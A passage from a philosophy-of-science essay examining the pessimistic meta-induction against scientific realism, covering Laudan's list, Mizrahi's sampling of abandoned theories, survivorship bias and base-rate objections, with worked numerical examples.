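where i is the angle at which the light arrives, measured from the perpendicular, and t is the angle at which it continues inside the glass. The reflected share of the energy is r². When light strikes ordinary glass almost head-on, r is about −0.2, so the glass reflects about 4 per cent. Maxwell's theory gives the same equation and the same 4 per cent. The amplitude describes a motion of the ether in Fresnel's theory, and the strength of an electric field in Maxwell's.

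Laudan holds that a theory is false if its central entity does not exist, which would make Fresnel's theory false. But even that verdict depends on a theory of reference. On the causal theory that Putnam adopted, a term refers to whatever causes the phenomena that led people to introduce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the objection that, on this theory, a term always refers to something as long as the phenomena have a cause. "Ether" could then refer to the electromagnetic field, and nearly all the terms on Laudan's list would refer to something.

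Fresnel was right about reflection if only his equations count. In 1989 John Worrall revived Poincaré's response to the pessimists, now called structural realism, which holds that we should believe in the mathematical structure of a successful theory and suspend judgment about what that structure describes. However, ether physics also included laws about the ether's density and its interaction with matter. Laudan points out that no later theory could retain these laws, because a theory on which the ether does not exist cannot assign it properties. Structural realists can therefore judge ether physics favourably only if they count some of its equations and not others.

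A third option is to count only the parts of the theory that produced its success. Psillos calls this strategy *divide et impera* ("divide and rule"), and the philosopher Philip Kitcher developed a similar one. The derivation of the bright spot requires that light waves reinforce or cancel one another and that the energy of light depend on the square of its amplitude. Fresnel described the amplitude as a displacement of ether molecules, but the derivation works equally well without them. On this view, the part of the theory that produced its success was true, and the ether contributed nothing to that success.

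Realists disagree about how far this differs from structural realism. Psillos takes the link between energy and amplitude to be a claim about what light is like, which goes beyond mathematical structure. The structural realist Ioannis Votsis replies that the link is a mathematical relation plus a quantity, amplitude, which is observable in the broad sense of being measurable. Vickers objects that almost any theoretical quantity would count as observable in that sense. The dispute hardly affects the audit, because both sides would take Fresnel's theory off the list.

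Whether Fresnel belongs on the list matters for the catch-all hypothesis. In the 1820s the main theories were that light consists of particles and that it consists of waves in an ether. If the right theory had to name the right entities, both were false and the catch-all hypothesis was true. But if the right equations or working parts were enough, Fresnel had already proposed the right theory and the catch-all hypothesis was false.

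### Whether the filters beg the question

Critics suspect that realists chose these standards to save their position. Realists first inferred from a theory's success that it was true, and later only that it was approximately true. They then required the success to include novel predictions, and later restricted the inference to the parts of the theory responsible for its success. Because of cases like Velikovsky's, they must now add that the predictions be risky. Vickers, who is trying to help realists, worries that such changes might merely preserve a degenerating project.

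The demand for novel predictions has the best defence. A theory built to fit certain facts will fit them whether or not it is true, so we have a reason to discount that kind of success that doesn't depend on Laudan's list. The idea is also much older than the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that successful novel predictions are a sign that a theory has captured real relations among things.

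The restriction to working parts is more vulnerable to criticism. Kyle Stanford argues that realists use present science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success. The two answers are then bound to agree, so their agreement is no evidence for realism. Psillos replies that one can find the source of a theory's success without knowing what replaced it. His example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Newton's theory of gravity, which explained 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Einstein credited this success to Newton's law of attraction, and he could do so without relying on his own theory.

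The example is good, but realists need a general test. Psillos proposed that a hypothesis is essential to a prediction if the prediction does not follow without it and no other suitable hypothesis is available to replace it. Lyons objected that "available" is too vague to apply to real cases. Alai (2021), in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*, agrees and offers a clearer condition, based on one of Vickers's: a hypothesis earns no credit if a weaker part of it would have been enough to make the prediction. Suppose Newton had said that a demigod lives in every massive body and pulls on the demigods in other bodies with a force proportional to the product of the masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. His predictions would have been just as accurate, but only the law of force would deserve belief. Similarly, Laplace used caloric to predict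 the speed of sound, but Psillos argues that the prediction did not depend on it.

Some cases are hard to treat this way. Sommerfeld predicted the fine structure of the hydrogen spectrum very accurately by assuming that electrons follow elliptical orbits with relativistic corrections. Modern quantum theory has no such orbits, and Vickers finds it implausible to call them either idle or approximately true. Alai also concedes that we cannot tell in advance which parts of a theory are essential, and thinks realists therefore can't reasonably be required to identify them. But this means a scientist today can learn from selective realism only that some part of a successful theory is probably true, not which part.

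### How the count changes

The table below applies some of these definitions to Laudan's twelve examples.

| What counts as success | What counts as false | How many of the twelve remain |
|---|---|---|
| Broad explanatory use and confirmed predictions | Central terms refer to nothing | 12 |
| The same, without the four that Psillos rejects by name | Central terms refer to nothing | 8 |
| A novel prediction, including Meckel's and Lorentz's | Central terms refer to nothing | 5 |
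| A novel prediction that philosophers generally accept | Central terms refer to nothing | 3 |
| A novel prediction that philosophers generally accept | Later science dropped the equations | At most 2 |
| A novel prediction that philosophers generally accept | The parts that produced the prediction are false | 0 to 3 |

The last row depends on whether the selective realists' replies succeed for caloric, phlogiston and the optical ether. A wider search raises the total again. Vickers's twenty episodes and the six theories that only Lyons includes make twenty-six.

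These totals can't be turned into failure rates, because the lists don't record how many successful theories have survived. A realist who shortens the list of failures by setting a stricter standard for success has not yet shown that present theories are any less likely to fail, since the stricter standard also excludes some theories that scientists still accept. Suppose that twelve successful theories have failed and 48 have survived, a failure rate of 20 per cent. Requiring a novel prediction might leave three failures and twelve survivors, which is still a rate of 20 per cent, or three failures and two survivors, which is a rate of 60 per cent.

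Lyons uses the list only as a set of counterexamples, so he does not seek a rate. He argues that if realists retreat to the claim that theories with novel success are usually approximately true, they leave the exceptions unexplained, even though these would be miracles by the realists' own argument. This objection may trouble realists, but it does not help estimate a catch-all probability. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, calls for random samples instead of hand-picked cases.

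Lyons observes that history supplies examples of successful theories that are not approximately true, but nobody can produce examples of successful theories that are approximately true without assuming what the realist is trying to prove. The best available denominator for the failure rate is therefore all successful theories, both those later judged false and those still accepted, though some of the latter may also be false.

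## Counting theories and drawing a fair sample

A failure rate is a fraction, so anyone estimating one has to decide what counts as a single theory and which theories to include in the total. Laudan's list of twelve doesn't answer either question. People who agree on all the historical facts can still get very different rates because they divide the history into theories differently.

### How many theories were there?

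Magnus and Callender doubt there is a neutral way to count past theories. They ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were, given that the theory changed over time and individual physicists understood it differently. Newton argued with geometrical diagrams, while Lagrange rewrote the subject as pure algebra in 1788. Physicists also disagreed about whether a force could act across empty space. Given these differences, a historian could defend counting one theory, five, or a dozen.

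In a hypothetical history of ten successful theories, scientists have abandoned four, including Newtonian mechanics. The other six include the modern evolutionary synthesis, which combines Darwin's natural selection with genetics. The synthesis could also count as several theories, one for each of its main claims.

| Way of counting | Abandoned | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory once | 4 | 10 | 40% |
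| Newtonian mechanics as five theories | 8 | 14 | 57% |
| Evolutionary synthesis as five theories | 4 | 14 | 29% |
| Both as five theories | 8 | 18 | 44% |

Every row describes the same history. Splitting every theory into the same number of pieces would leave the rate at 40 per cent, so the distortion comes from splitting abandoned theories more finely than surviving ones, or the reverse.

In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach calls counting theories a "messy business" and avoids it. He can do so because he only asks whether history refutes realism, and he thinks more than one or two counterexamples would be trouble enough. Anyone who wants a probability for the catch-all hypothesis has to count, but Fahrbach concludes in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* that it makes little sense to state the induction more precisely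 than with the words "most" and "some".

Counting questions instead of theories may be easier. Ruhmkorff defines a domain as a single scientific issue, such as how temperature and pressure interact, together with a set of mutually inconsistent theories of which exactly one is true. Newtonian mechanics then counts once as a theory of projectiles and once as a theory of planetary orbits, and historians don't have to decide how many versions of it there were. Counting by question also suits the catch-all hypothesis, which always concerns the theories proposed on a particular question. Historians would still have to decide how finely to divide the questions, but they could do that before looking up what happened to the theories.

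Calculating the total also requires deciding which theories to include. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, grants that we might be able to define the set of successful theories, but sees no way to define the set of theories that were both false and unsuccessful. That set might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything in the journals. An estimate of the replacement rate can avoid this problem because it concerns only theories that scientists once accepted.

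### Ninety changes in one field

Even a perfect count of replaced theories can mislead. In 2002 the philosopher Marc Lange described what he called the turnover fallacy, which Saatsi explains with a company whose board of ten directors has changed 240 times in ten years. Nine directors may have kept their seats the whole time while the tenth seat changed hands 240 times, so a new director can't conclude from the total that most of the board will be gone within a year.

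Suppose that science has ten fields, and that each accepts one theory at a time. Nine have kept their first theory throughout. The tenth has gone through 91 theories and still accepts the last one. Scientists have therefore accepted 100 theories in all and abandoned 90. A pessimist who projects this 90 per cent onto the ten current theories will expect nine to fail, even though nine of the ten come from fields where no theory has ever failed.

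Lange thinks the pessimist needs a different premise, that at most past moments most of the theories then accepted were false by current standards. In the example, at any moment before the last change, only one of the ten accepted theories would later be abandoned. This method therefore gives a rate of abandonment of 10 per cent, while the other gives 90 per cent. Both figures are correct, but someone who wants to know how many of today's accepted theories will last needs the first. Lange adds that this premise is harder to support than the usual one, since a long list of abandoned theories does not establish it.

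Saatsi replies that none of this affects Laudan's argument, because its conclusion is about the link between success and truth, not about which theories scientists will replace. Saatsi also gives a version of the argument that does apply to current theories. Most successful theories, past and present together, are false by current standards. Realists have offered no sign of truth except success, and the abandoned theories were successful too. So any current theory is probably false, even in a field where no theory has ever been replaced. Such a theory's long survival would count in its favor only if truth were the best explanation of success combined with long survival, and Saatsi knows of no good argument that it is.

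This reply successfully defends Laudan, but 90 per cent is still not a good estimate for the nine stable theories. The figure depends on counting all ten current theories as true, because a theory is "false by current standards" when it conflicts with them. A Bayesian also has to use all the evidence, which surely includes the fact that one field has changed its theory ninety times and another never has. Saatsi accepts that a realist may deny that present theories are like past ones. He only insists that this attacks one of the pessimist's premises rather than exposing a fallacy, a distinction that makes no difference to someone estimating a probability.

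Is real science as lopsided as the example? Fahrbach thinks it reasonable to pool the fields, since Laudan's cases come from physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and elsewhere, though he warns that some fields may have had many more changes than others. His notation shows how much the pessimist would have to establish. If there are N fields with one current theory each, and scientists have abandoned R successful theories, the share abandoned is

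R / (R + N)

In the lopsided example this is 90/(90 + 10). If every field had changed its theory exactly once, R would equal N and the share would be one half. To reach Laudan's guess of six failures for every survivor, fields would need to have changed their theories six times on average. A dozen cases from several disciplines show that change was not confined to one field, but they come nowhere near showing an average of six changes per field.

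An alternative is to make a separate, local induction for each field. Elliott (2023), in *How and Why to Localise the Scientific Realism Debate*, argues that historical inductions are tests of scientific methods, so an induction over the whole of science is sound only if science has a single method, and the consensus seems to be that it does not. Elliott would group cases by the kind of difficulty scientists faced, such as subject matter that was inaccessible or kept changing. The restless field would then be evidence about other fields with the same difficulty, but would be little evidence about the nine quiet ones. However, each group would contain fewer cases than science as a whole, so its rate would be less certain.

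### Mizrahi's random samples

In 2001 the philosopher Peter Lewis wrote that testing realism against history would take a thorough survey of past theories, true and false, successful and unsuccessful, and that no one had attempted anything like it. Mizrahi made a start in 2013 by searching for the word "theory" in Oxford's dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics and its companion to the history of modern science. Mizrahi used the word as the unit because it is unclear whether something like the evolutionary synthesis is one theory or several. The search found 124 instances, and Mizrahi drew 40 of them at random. Scientists had abandoned six of the 40, or 15 per cent. In a similar sample of 40 scientific laws, they had abandoned five.

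Wray called this work preliminary and asked for more of it. Mizrahi responded in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* by searching the companion and the dictionaries of chemistry and physics for "theory", "entity" and "posit" (something that exists according to a theory). The search returned 1,046 entries, and Mizrahi again drew 40 at random. Scientists still accept 32 of them, including atoms, enzymes and quarks. They have abandoned three: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis, an old account of how embryos form. Mizrahi classed the other five as debated, including superstrings and the multiverse.

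| Sample | Abandoned | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theories (2013) | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| Laws (2013) | 5 of 40 | 12.5% | 5% to 26% |
| Posits (later paper) | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 3% to 20% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to show how far a share found in a small sample may be from the share in the whole population. If p is the share in a sample of n, the ends of the interval are

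[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For the 2013 theories, p is 0.15 and n is 40, which gives (0.198 ± 0.121)/1.096, or about 0.07 and 0.29. An interval calculated this way will contain the true share in roughly 95 of every 100 random samples.

Forty is a small sample, but if these were fair samples of successful theories, the share abandoned so far would almost certainly be below a third, and we could rule out Laudan's six in seven. Counting the debated cases as failures raises the 2013 figure to about 27 per cent and the later one to 20 per cent, which is still far from "most". Superstrings, one of the debated cases, should not be in the total at all, because a replacement rate covers only accepted theories and physicists never generally accepted superstrings.

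These rates are lower than a pessimist would expect, but they are not negligible. The blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) remarks that something that happens 15 or 27 per cent of the time does not feel like a miracle. Many realists could accept such a rate, but a Bayesian who had assigned a probability of 1 per cent to the catch-all hypothesis could not ignore it.

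### Who gets into a dictionary

The Wilson interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. A much more serious problem is that Mizrahi may have sampled from the wrong population. According to the same blog post, modern dictionaries of physics and chemistry are much less likely than a history of science to mention discarded theories, because they explain terms that people use now. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group only by the members that lasted long enough to be counted.

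Mizrahi found six abandoned theories and 34 others, a failure rate of 15 per cent. If a surviving theory is twice as likely as an abandoned one to have an entry, the six abandoned theories represent twelve, and the corrected rate is 12 out of 46, or 26 per cent.

| How much likelier a survivor is to have an entry | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 15% |
| 2 times | 26% |
| 5 times | 47% |
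| 10 times | 64% |
| 34 times | 86% |

The last row is Laudan's six in seven. Nobody knows the true ratio, and thirty-four may not be too high, since a chemistry dictionary has little reason to include most of what chemists believed in 1780. Mizrahi points out that these dictionaries have entries on discarded ideas such as caloric and phlogiston, which shows that the ratio is not infinite. Working out the rate from the historical companion alone, as the blog post suggests, could tell us more, although historians may write more about famous failures than about forgotten ones.

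The entries also divide science unevenly. Five of the 32 accepted posits are ions or arrangements of ions, three more are kinds of chemical bond, and "mesomerism" and "resonance" are two names for the same thing. But a single entry, "ether", covers everything from Fresnel's elastic medium to Lorentz's ether. Merging the ions, the bonds and the two synonyms leaves 33 posits and raises the failure rate from 7.5 to 9 per cent. Splitting the ether into five theories would then raise it to 7 out of 37, or 19 per cent. The sorting is also debatable. Mizrahi lists "jumping genes" as debated, although biologists have accepted for decades that some stretches of DNA move around the genome.

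A deeper problem is that many of the 40 are not theories. "Electron density" is a quantity, roughly how likely one is to find an electron in a given place, and it could survive considerable change in physicists' views about electrons. "Atom" has already outlasted several theories. Dalton thought that atoms were indivisible, Thomson that electrons sat inside a sphere of positive charge, Rutherford that they surrounded a tiny nucleus, and Bohr that they circled it in fixed orbits. Quantum mechanics replaced all of these pictures. Counting theories of the atom therefore gives four failures out of five, but the atom itself survived, so counting posits gives no failures out of one.

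Mizrahi considers a related objection, that words such as "atom" and "planet" have changed what they refer to. Mizrahi replies using the causal theory of reference, which allows a word to keep its referent while beliefs about that referent change. The theory may be right, but it makes the sample less useful here. If "atom" can go on referring to atoms while scientists discard one account of them after another, then the word's survival is little evidence that anybody had proposed the right account.

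Some philosophers would count only fundamental theories, since the realism debate is usually about those. According to the blog post, probably not all of the 2013 sample would qualify. It mentions RRKM theory, which predicts how fast energised molecules break apart. But Magnus and Callender argue that it is hard to say which theories are fundamental, and that the answer changes. Thermodynamics might have seemed fundamental when people thought heat was a fluid, and again when some physicists thought everything was energy, but it clearly isn't today. A strict enough definition of "fundamental" could also leave no theories to sample.

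Mizrahi also tried to avoid relying on dictionaries by searching the publisher Springer's journals for forms of the word "posit". Fifty results from life-science articles published between 1982 and 2016 yielded 32 current posits, and fifty from physics yielded 42. Mizrahi compares these totals with the twelve theories on Laudan's list. We can't infer a rate from this comparison, because Mizrahi could have lengthened the list of current posits by drawing more results. Recent articles are also unlikely to posit abandoned entities such as phlogiston. The physics list includes the multiverse, which Mizrahi had classed as debated in the other sample.

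### Theories that have not failed yet

Even if we could correct all of this and found that scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of the theories they ever accepted, it would not follow that the other 85 per cent were true, or even that they would last. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends and some of the patients are still alive. They know that these patients lived to the end of the trial, but not how much longer they will live. Statisticians call such observations right-censored.

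The effect is largest for recent theories. Scientists built them to fit the data then available, and conflicting results have had little time to turn up. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every theory fails exactly a hundred years after scientists accept it. If 85 per cent of the theories in a sample were accepted less than a hundred years ago, the sample will show a failure rate of 15 per cent, as Mizrahi's did, even though every theory in it will eventually fail.

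The usual remedy is to record when scientists accepted each theory and how long it has lasted, so that a theory from 1850 counts as stronger evidence of durability than one from 2010. Mizrahi's table of 40 posits has no dates, but the same paper gives timelines for a few ideas, such as phlogiston (about 1703 to 1780) and caloric (about 1783 to 1850), and compares them with oxygen and the molecule, which have lasted more than two centuries. Mizrahi argues that scientists could give up oxygen, but that nothing in its record makes this likely. That is fair for oxygen, but the sample also includes quarks, which physicists proposed only in 1964.

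The share of theories abandoned so far is therefore a minimum for the share that scientists will eventually abandon. The share that is false may be higher still, because a false theory can survive forever if nobody thinks of a better one. A survey of abandoned theories cannot detect such a case, even though the catch-all hypothesis is true in it and stays true.

### Following old textbooks forward

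A better sample would start from the past. A historian could list the accepted answer to each question in the standard textbooks of 1900 for every major science, draw 200 of these answers at random and find out what became of them. Textbook writers in 1900 did not know which theories would last, so the list would not favor those that did. Every theory would also have had the same period, more than a century, in which to fail.

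This design also deals with Lange's problem, because it counts one theory per question at a single moment. A field that went through 91 theories contributes only the one it accepted in 1900. Repeating the count for 1850 and 1950 would show whether most accepted theories were false at most past moments, which is the premise Lange said the pessimist needs. With a sample of 200, if 15 per cent of the answers had failed, the Wilson interval would run from about 11 to 21 per cent, less than half as wide as Mizrahi's.

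The people who divide the textbooks into questions should not be the ones who judge the answers, or they might split the failures more finely than the successes. For each failure, the judges should also record whether anyone had already proposed the theory that replaced it. The physics textbooks of 1900 described light as a wave in the ether, and nobody had yet proposed special relativity, so that failure would count towards the catch-all probability. The geologists' belief in fixed continents would not count, because Wegener had already proposed that continents move.

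Textbooks are also biased, because their authors prefer settled results and leave out much of what researchers are arguing about. A rate taken from them would not suit a new and barely tested proposal. Choosing a date is difficult too. The blog post *How Common Are Science Failures?* tries to estimate how often whole scientific fields go badly wrong, and counts only fairly recent mistakes because Aristotle's errors are weak evidence about modern science. That seems sensible, but the more recent the starting date, the less time the theories have had to fail. Textbooks from 1990 come from a scientific world much more like ours than the far smaller one of 1900, but many of their mistakes may not have been found yet.

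## The charge that the argument ignores base rates

A historian who found that 15 per cent of the answers in the textbooks of 1900 had since failed could not conclude that 15 per cent of today's textbook answers are wrong, because today's scientists may be choosing among better theories than their predecessors had. Several philosophers have generalised this worry, objecting that both the pessimistic induction and the no-miracles argument ignore the base rate, which is the proportion of true theories in the pool from which the successful ones come.

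### A test that is usually right

Magnus and Callender explain the mistake with an imaginary disease that one person in 1,000 has. A test given before symptoms appear is positive for everyone with the disease, but also for 5 per cent of healthy people. If doctors test 1,000 people, they should expect about 51 positive results, one from the person who is ill and about 50 from people who are not. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 1 in 51 chance of having the disease, or about 2 per cent.

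Most people guess much higher. Devitt, in *The “No-Miracles Argument” Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, describes a version of the problem once set to staff and students at Harvard Medical School, most of whom answered 95 per cent. That is the chance that a healthy person tests negative, not the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. Their answer would have been about right if half the people tested had the disease, because there would then be 500 true positives for every 25 false ones.

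In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson objected that the no-miracles argument contains the same mistake. According to that argument, true theories nearly always succeed and false ones hardly ever do, so a successful theory is very probably true. Success corresponds to the positive test result and truth to the disease. If only one candidate theory in 1,000 is true, and 5 per cent of the false ones succeed, a successful theory has only about a 2 per cent chance of being true. The argument gives no reason to think true theories are more common than this, which is all Howson's objection requires.

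### Lewis's charge against the pessimists

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, independently made the same point against Putnam and Laudan. If he is right, realists need not dispute the historical examples. Laudan infers that success is an unreliable sign of truth because so many successful theories were false. Lewis uses the medical definition of reliability, which requires low rates of false positives and false negatives. Most positive results from a reliable test can still be false if nearly everyone who takes it is healthy, as with the disease test.

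Suppose that 95 per cent of true theories succeed and only 10 per cent of false ones do. Suppose also that past scientists had 1,000 theories, of which 50 were true, and that scientists today also have 1,000, of which 500 are true.

| | Past pool | Present pool |
|---|---|---|
| True theories | 50 | 500 |
| False theories | 950 | 500 |
| True and successful | 47.5 | 475 |
| False and successful | 95 | 50 |
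| Share of successful theories that are true | 33% | 90% |

Two thirds of the successful past theories were false, so a pessimist could easily compile a list like Laudan's. Yet about 90 per cent of the successful present theories are true. Success is an equally good test of truth in both periods, and the results differ only because a larger share of all theories, successful or not, is true in the present.

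The general rule is easiest to state in odds. If b is the base rate, S stands for success and T for truth, then the odds that a successful theory is true are

[P(S | T) / P(S | not T)] × [b / (1 − b)]

The first factor measures the strength of the test and is 9.5 in this example. The second is the odds that a theory is true before anyone considers its success, which are 1 to 19 in the past pool and 1 to 1 in the present one. With a test this strong, most successful theories are true if more than about one in ten theories in the pool is true.

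A high rate of falsehood among successful theories can therefore arise because few theories in the pool were true or because success is a poor test of truth, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. If 300 theories in the past pool had been true and 81 per cent of the false ones had succeeded, two thirds of the successful theories would also have been false, but success would have been almost worthless as a sign of truth. Historians could distinguish the two cases by counting the unsuccessful theories too, because about 14 per cent of all theories succeed in the first case and about 85 per cent in the second. According to Saatsi, Lewis proposed for this reason that pessimists take a random sample of theories known to be false and find out how many were successful.

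### A reliable test may not be enough

Wray (2011), in *Success and truth in the realism/anti-realism debate*, accepts this arithmetic but does not see how it helps realists. Lewis chose his figures to reproduce Laudan's guess that six successful theories were later rejected for every one that survived. He assumes that one theory in 25 is true, that a fifth of true theories are unsuccessful, and that a fifth of false theories are successful. Out of 125 theories, 28 are then successful, of which four are true and 24 are false. Only one of the 97 unsuccessful theories is true. Success is therefore a good test for deciding which theories to discard, but someone who believed every theory that passed it would be wrong six times out of seven.

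Wray then makes the assumptions more favourable. If one theory in ten is true, and nine-tenths of true theories but only one-tenth of false ones succeed, then 100 theories include nine successful true ones and nine successful false ones. A successful theory still has only an even chance of being true. Realists who want us to believe current theories must show that most successful theories are true, and the reliability of success as a test of truth does not establish that. Lewis concedes this, and claims only to have shown that Laudan's examples do not prove success unreliable.

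Wray also doubts that theories have had to meet the same standard of success throughout history. Renaissance astronomers were often satisfied if they could predict a planet's position to within 15 degrees, while by Copernicus's time the competing theories were typically accurate to within five. More false theories can meet a loose standard than a strict one, so the rate of false positives was presumably higher in the past. Wray intends this as a further objection to Lewis, but it could help a realist resist a projection from the past. If the share of false theories that succeed fell from 10 to 5 per cent, even the poor past pool in the table would contain as many successful theories that are true as successful theories that are false. Wray warns that greater accuracy is not in itself a sign of truth. Physicists made Newton's theory more and more accurate for two centuries before they gave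 it up.

### Known or assumed

Magnus and Callender apply the charge to both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction, and use it to explain why the debate never ends. Pessimists look for more theories that were successful but false. Realists answer with stricter definitions of success, which fewer false theories can meet. Neither side can measure the base rate, which both need to reach a conclusion about present theories. However many successful but false theories the pessimists find, a realist can always assume a base rate that accommodates them.

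Magnus and Callender then present the realist with a dilemma about the proportion of our current theories that are true. If we can estimate it, we must have some independent reason to think that a theory is very likely true, and the no-miracles argument is superfluous. If we can't, the realist has to assume that many current theories are true, which begs the question against the anti-realist.

Doctors can escape this dilemma. They may know how many people were exposed to an infection, they can give a more expensive test to everyone who failed the cheap one, and they can wait for symptoms. True theories never develop signs that identify them as true but, as Magnus and Callender write, "will merely continue to be true."

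Knowing the base rate does not seem to make the argument superfluous. Suppose we learned that 30 per cent of candidate theories are true. That would be no reason to believe any particular one of them, but with the test in the table, learning that a theory was successful would raise its probability from 30 to 80 per cent. A medical test is likewise useful to a doctor who already knows how common a disease is. The realist's problem is instead that nobody knows how to find the base rate.

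A Bayesian might reply that the base rate is just a prior probability, which each person may set by their own judgement. Magnus and Callender allow that this can work for particular entities, since realists and anti-realists might have agreed on reasonable priors before the evidence came in. But they cannot imagine how anyone would find reasonable priors for science as a whole.

Magnus and Callender distinguish wholesale arguments from retail ones. A wholesale argument, such as the no-miracles argument or the pessimistic induction, is about all or most of the theories in mature science. A retail argument concerns one kind of thing, such as atoms or neutrinos. Scientists came to accept atoms in the early twentieth century because of Einstein's and Smoluchowski's theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, and Jean Perrin's experiments on it. Nobody argued that most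 atomic theories turn out to be true. When a retail argument needs a base rate, scientists can often find one. Physicists looking for the W particle, which carries the weak nuclear force, had to know how often other events would mimic it, and they could work this out from independently tested theories of the other particles.

Magnus and Callender recommend giving up wholesale arguments, though they admit that these differ from retail arguments only in degree. A single failure rate for all of science is near the wholesale extreme. A rate for one field over one period is closer to retail, and we have at least some hope of finding out whether its pool has changed.

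### Are theories drawn from a pool?

Saatsi defends the pessimistic induction against Lewis partly by questioning which false and unsuccessful theories to count. The table above shows why the choice matters. If a historian included every crank's proposal in the pool of past theories, the number of false theories might rise from 950 to 9,500 with no new successes. The false-positive rate would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, making success a far more reliable test by Lewis's definition. But the successful theories would be the same ones as before, and two thirds of them would still be false. Saatsi reasonably asks why the extra theories should matter, since he thinks realism cannot depend on how many bad ideas scientists happen to produce.

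Saatsi also complains that Lewis gives no principled reason to think that the present differs from the past. Lewis's realist has to say that successful theories were once rare and are now common. Saatsi thinks a casual look through the *Journal of Mathematical Physics* is enough to make this unbelievable.

In the example with the cranks, the share of successful theories that were false stays at two thirds however many unsuccessful theories we include. A historian can therefore estimate the past failure rate without knowing the base rate. The base rate becomes a problem only when we apply the result to another period.

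In *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, Worrall defends both arguments and thinks the charge applies only to bad formal versions of them. Scientists develop new theories systematically out of old ones that have run into trouble, rather than drawing theories from an urn and then checking whether they are successful. Worrall also finds it "fanciful" to suppose that 24 theories in 25 used to be false and that well under half are false now. In his view, a sensible realist claims that each fundamental theory is closer to the truth than the one before it, even if all of them are strictly false, and does not claim that the proportion of true theories has risen.

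Worrall's version of the no-miracles argument concerns one theory at a time. He thinks it would be incredible for Fresnel's theory to predict the bright spot behind a disc if the theory were not at least roughly right. He points out that Magnus and Callender's favourite retail arguments rely on the same intuition, since Perrin's results are evidence for atoms only because they would be so surprising if atomic theory were completely wrong.

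He also explains why the false-positive rate is so hard to estimate for a single theory. The rival to Fresnel's theory, that light consists of particles, implied that there would be no bright spot. If it had been the only alternative, the experiment would have proved Fresnel right whatever the base rate. But some theory nobody had thought of might also have predicted the spot, and nobody could say how probable that was. This is the difficulty Salmon found with the catch-all hypothesis. A realist who wants to calculate how strongly a successful prediction supports a theory therefore needs the quantity that the historical record was supposed to supply.

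Worrall argues that every fundamental theory in mature science has replaced an accepted theory that contradicts it. He challenges anyone who expects our fundamental theories to last to show that our evidence differs from our predecessors' in kind, and not just in amount. Otherwise, we should expect these theories to be replaced too. Better evidence is not enough, he argues, just as a sprint record can still be broken even though it is faster than the previous ones. He answers this challenge with structural realism, saying that the equations will largely survive. He does not expect the same replacement of lower-level theories, such as the theory that a water molecule contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, because scientists have kept the great majority of them. This is a good reason to calculate separate replacement rates for fundamental and lower-level theories.

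### Replies that concern only the no-miracles argument

Other replies to the charge defend only the no-miracles argument, not the pessimistic induction. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the charge assumes random sampling. In an example that Devitt quotes, a doctor sends a patient for the test because the patient already has symptoms of the disease. The proportion of ill people in the whole population is then the wrong base rate. If one in five of the patients sent for testing is ill, 1,000 tests will give 200 true positives and 40 false ones, so a patient who tests positive has an 83 per cent chance of being ill. Scientists likewise don't choose which theories to test at random.

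This is true, but it replaces one unknown base rate with another. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, adds that if scientists discard the obviously bad theories before testing, the false theories that remain will probably succeed more often. Careful selection therefore makes success weaker evidence that a theory is true, even though it raises the share of true theories among those tested.

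Devitt goes further and restricts realism to well-established theories, meaning those that scientists have tested thoroughly and now agree on. A theory can't become well established without being successful, so success doesn't distinguish the true theories in this group from the false ones. The only base rate left is the proportion of well-established theories that are true. Devitt says the realist does not neglect this base rate because it "is the thesis". He compares the realist to someone who argues that most chefs at three-star restaurants trained at elite cooking schools, a claim on which the training of cooks in general has no bearing.

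Devitt has shown that realists need not commit the fallacy, but not that their conclusion is true, and he himself thinks the no-miracles argument is weak. His restriction to accepted theories is still useful for estimation, because a replacement rate also covers only those theories. We therefore need to know only whether accepted theories today resemble those of the past, not how many rejected theories were true or how often false theories succeed. Devitt answers the pessimistic induction separately, by arguing that scientific methods have improved over recent centuries.

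The most recent defence is Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, which supports a proposal that Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann made in 2018. They estimate the base rate from the success rate of a whole field. Let R be the proportion of tested theories in a field that succeeded, and let k be the highest probability with which a false theory succeeds. False theories can then account for a success rate of at most k, and true ones must account for the rest, so

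P(T) ≥ R − k

If half the theories in a field succeed and k is 0.1, then out of every 100 theories, 50 succeed and at most 10 of those are false. So at least 40 per cent of all the theories are true, and at most a fifth of the successful ones are false. More generally, most successful theories are true whenever R is more than twice k.

The philosopher Florian Boge asked why the success of other theories in a field should be evidence about a new one. If some weather forecasters in ancient Greece did fairly well, that would be little reason to trust a forecaster we had never heard of. Nyström replies that without further information we can only treat the new theory as a random pick from its field, and that anyone who thinks it is special should say why. This is a sensible default, and pessimists who project a failure rate onto present theories need a similar one. But Boge's example shows how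 easily further information can override it.

Nyström grants that the proposal does not show that false theories rarely succeed. If the theories in a field fall into five groups of equal size, and each group contradicts the others, at most a fifth of the theories can be true. If half of all the theories succeed, then at least 37.5 per cent of the false ones must succeed. A pessimist can therefore accept the formula and reject the low value of k. The proposal makes the no-miracles argument valid, but historians would still have to find out how often false theories succeed.

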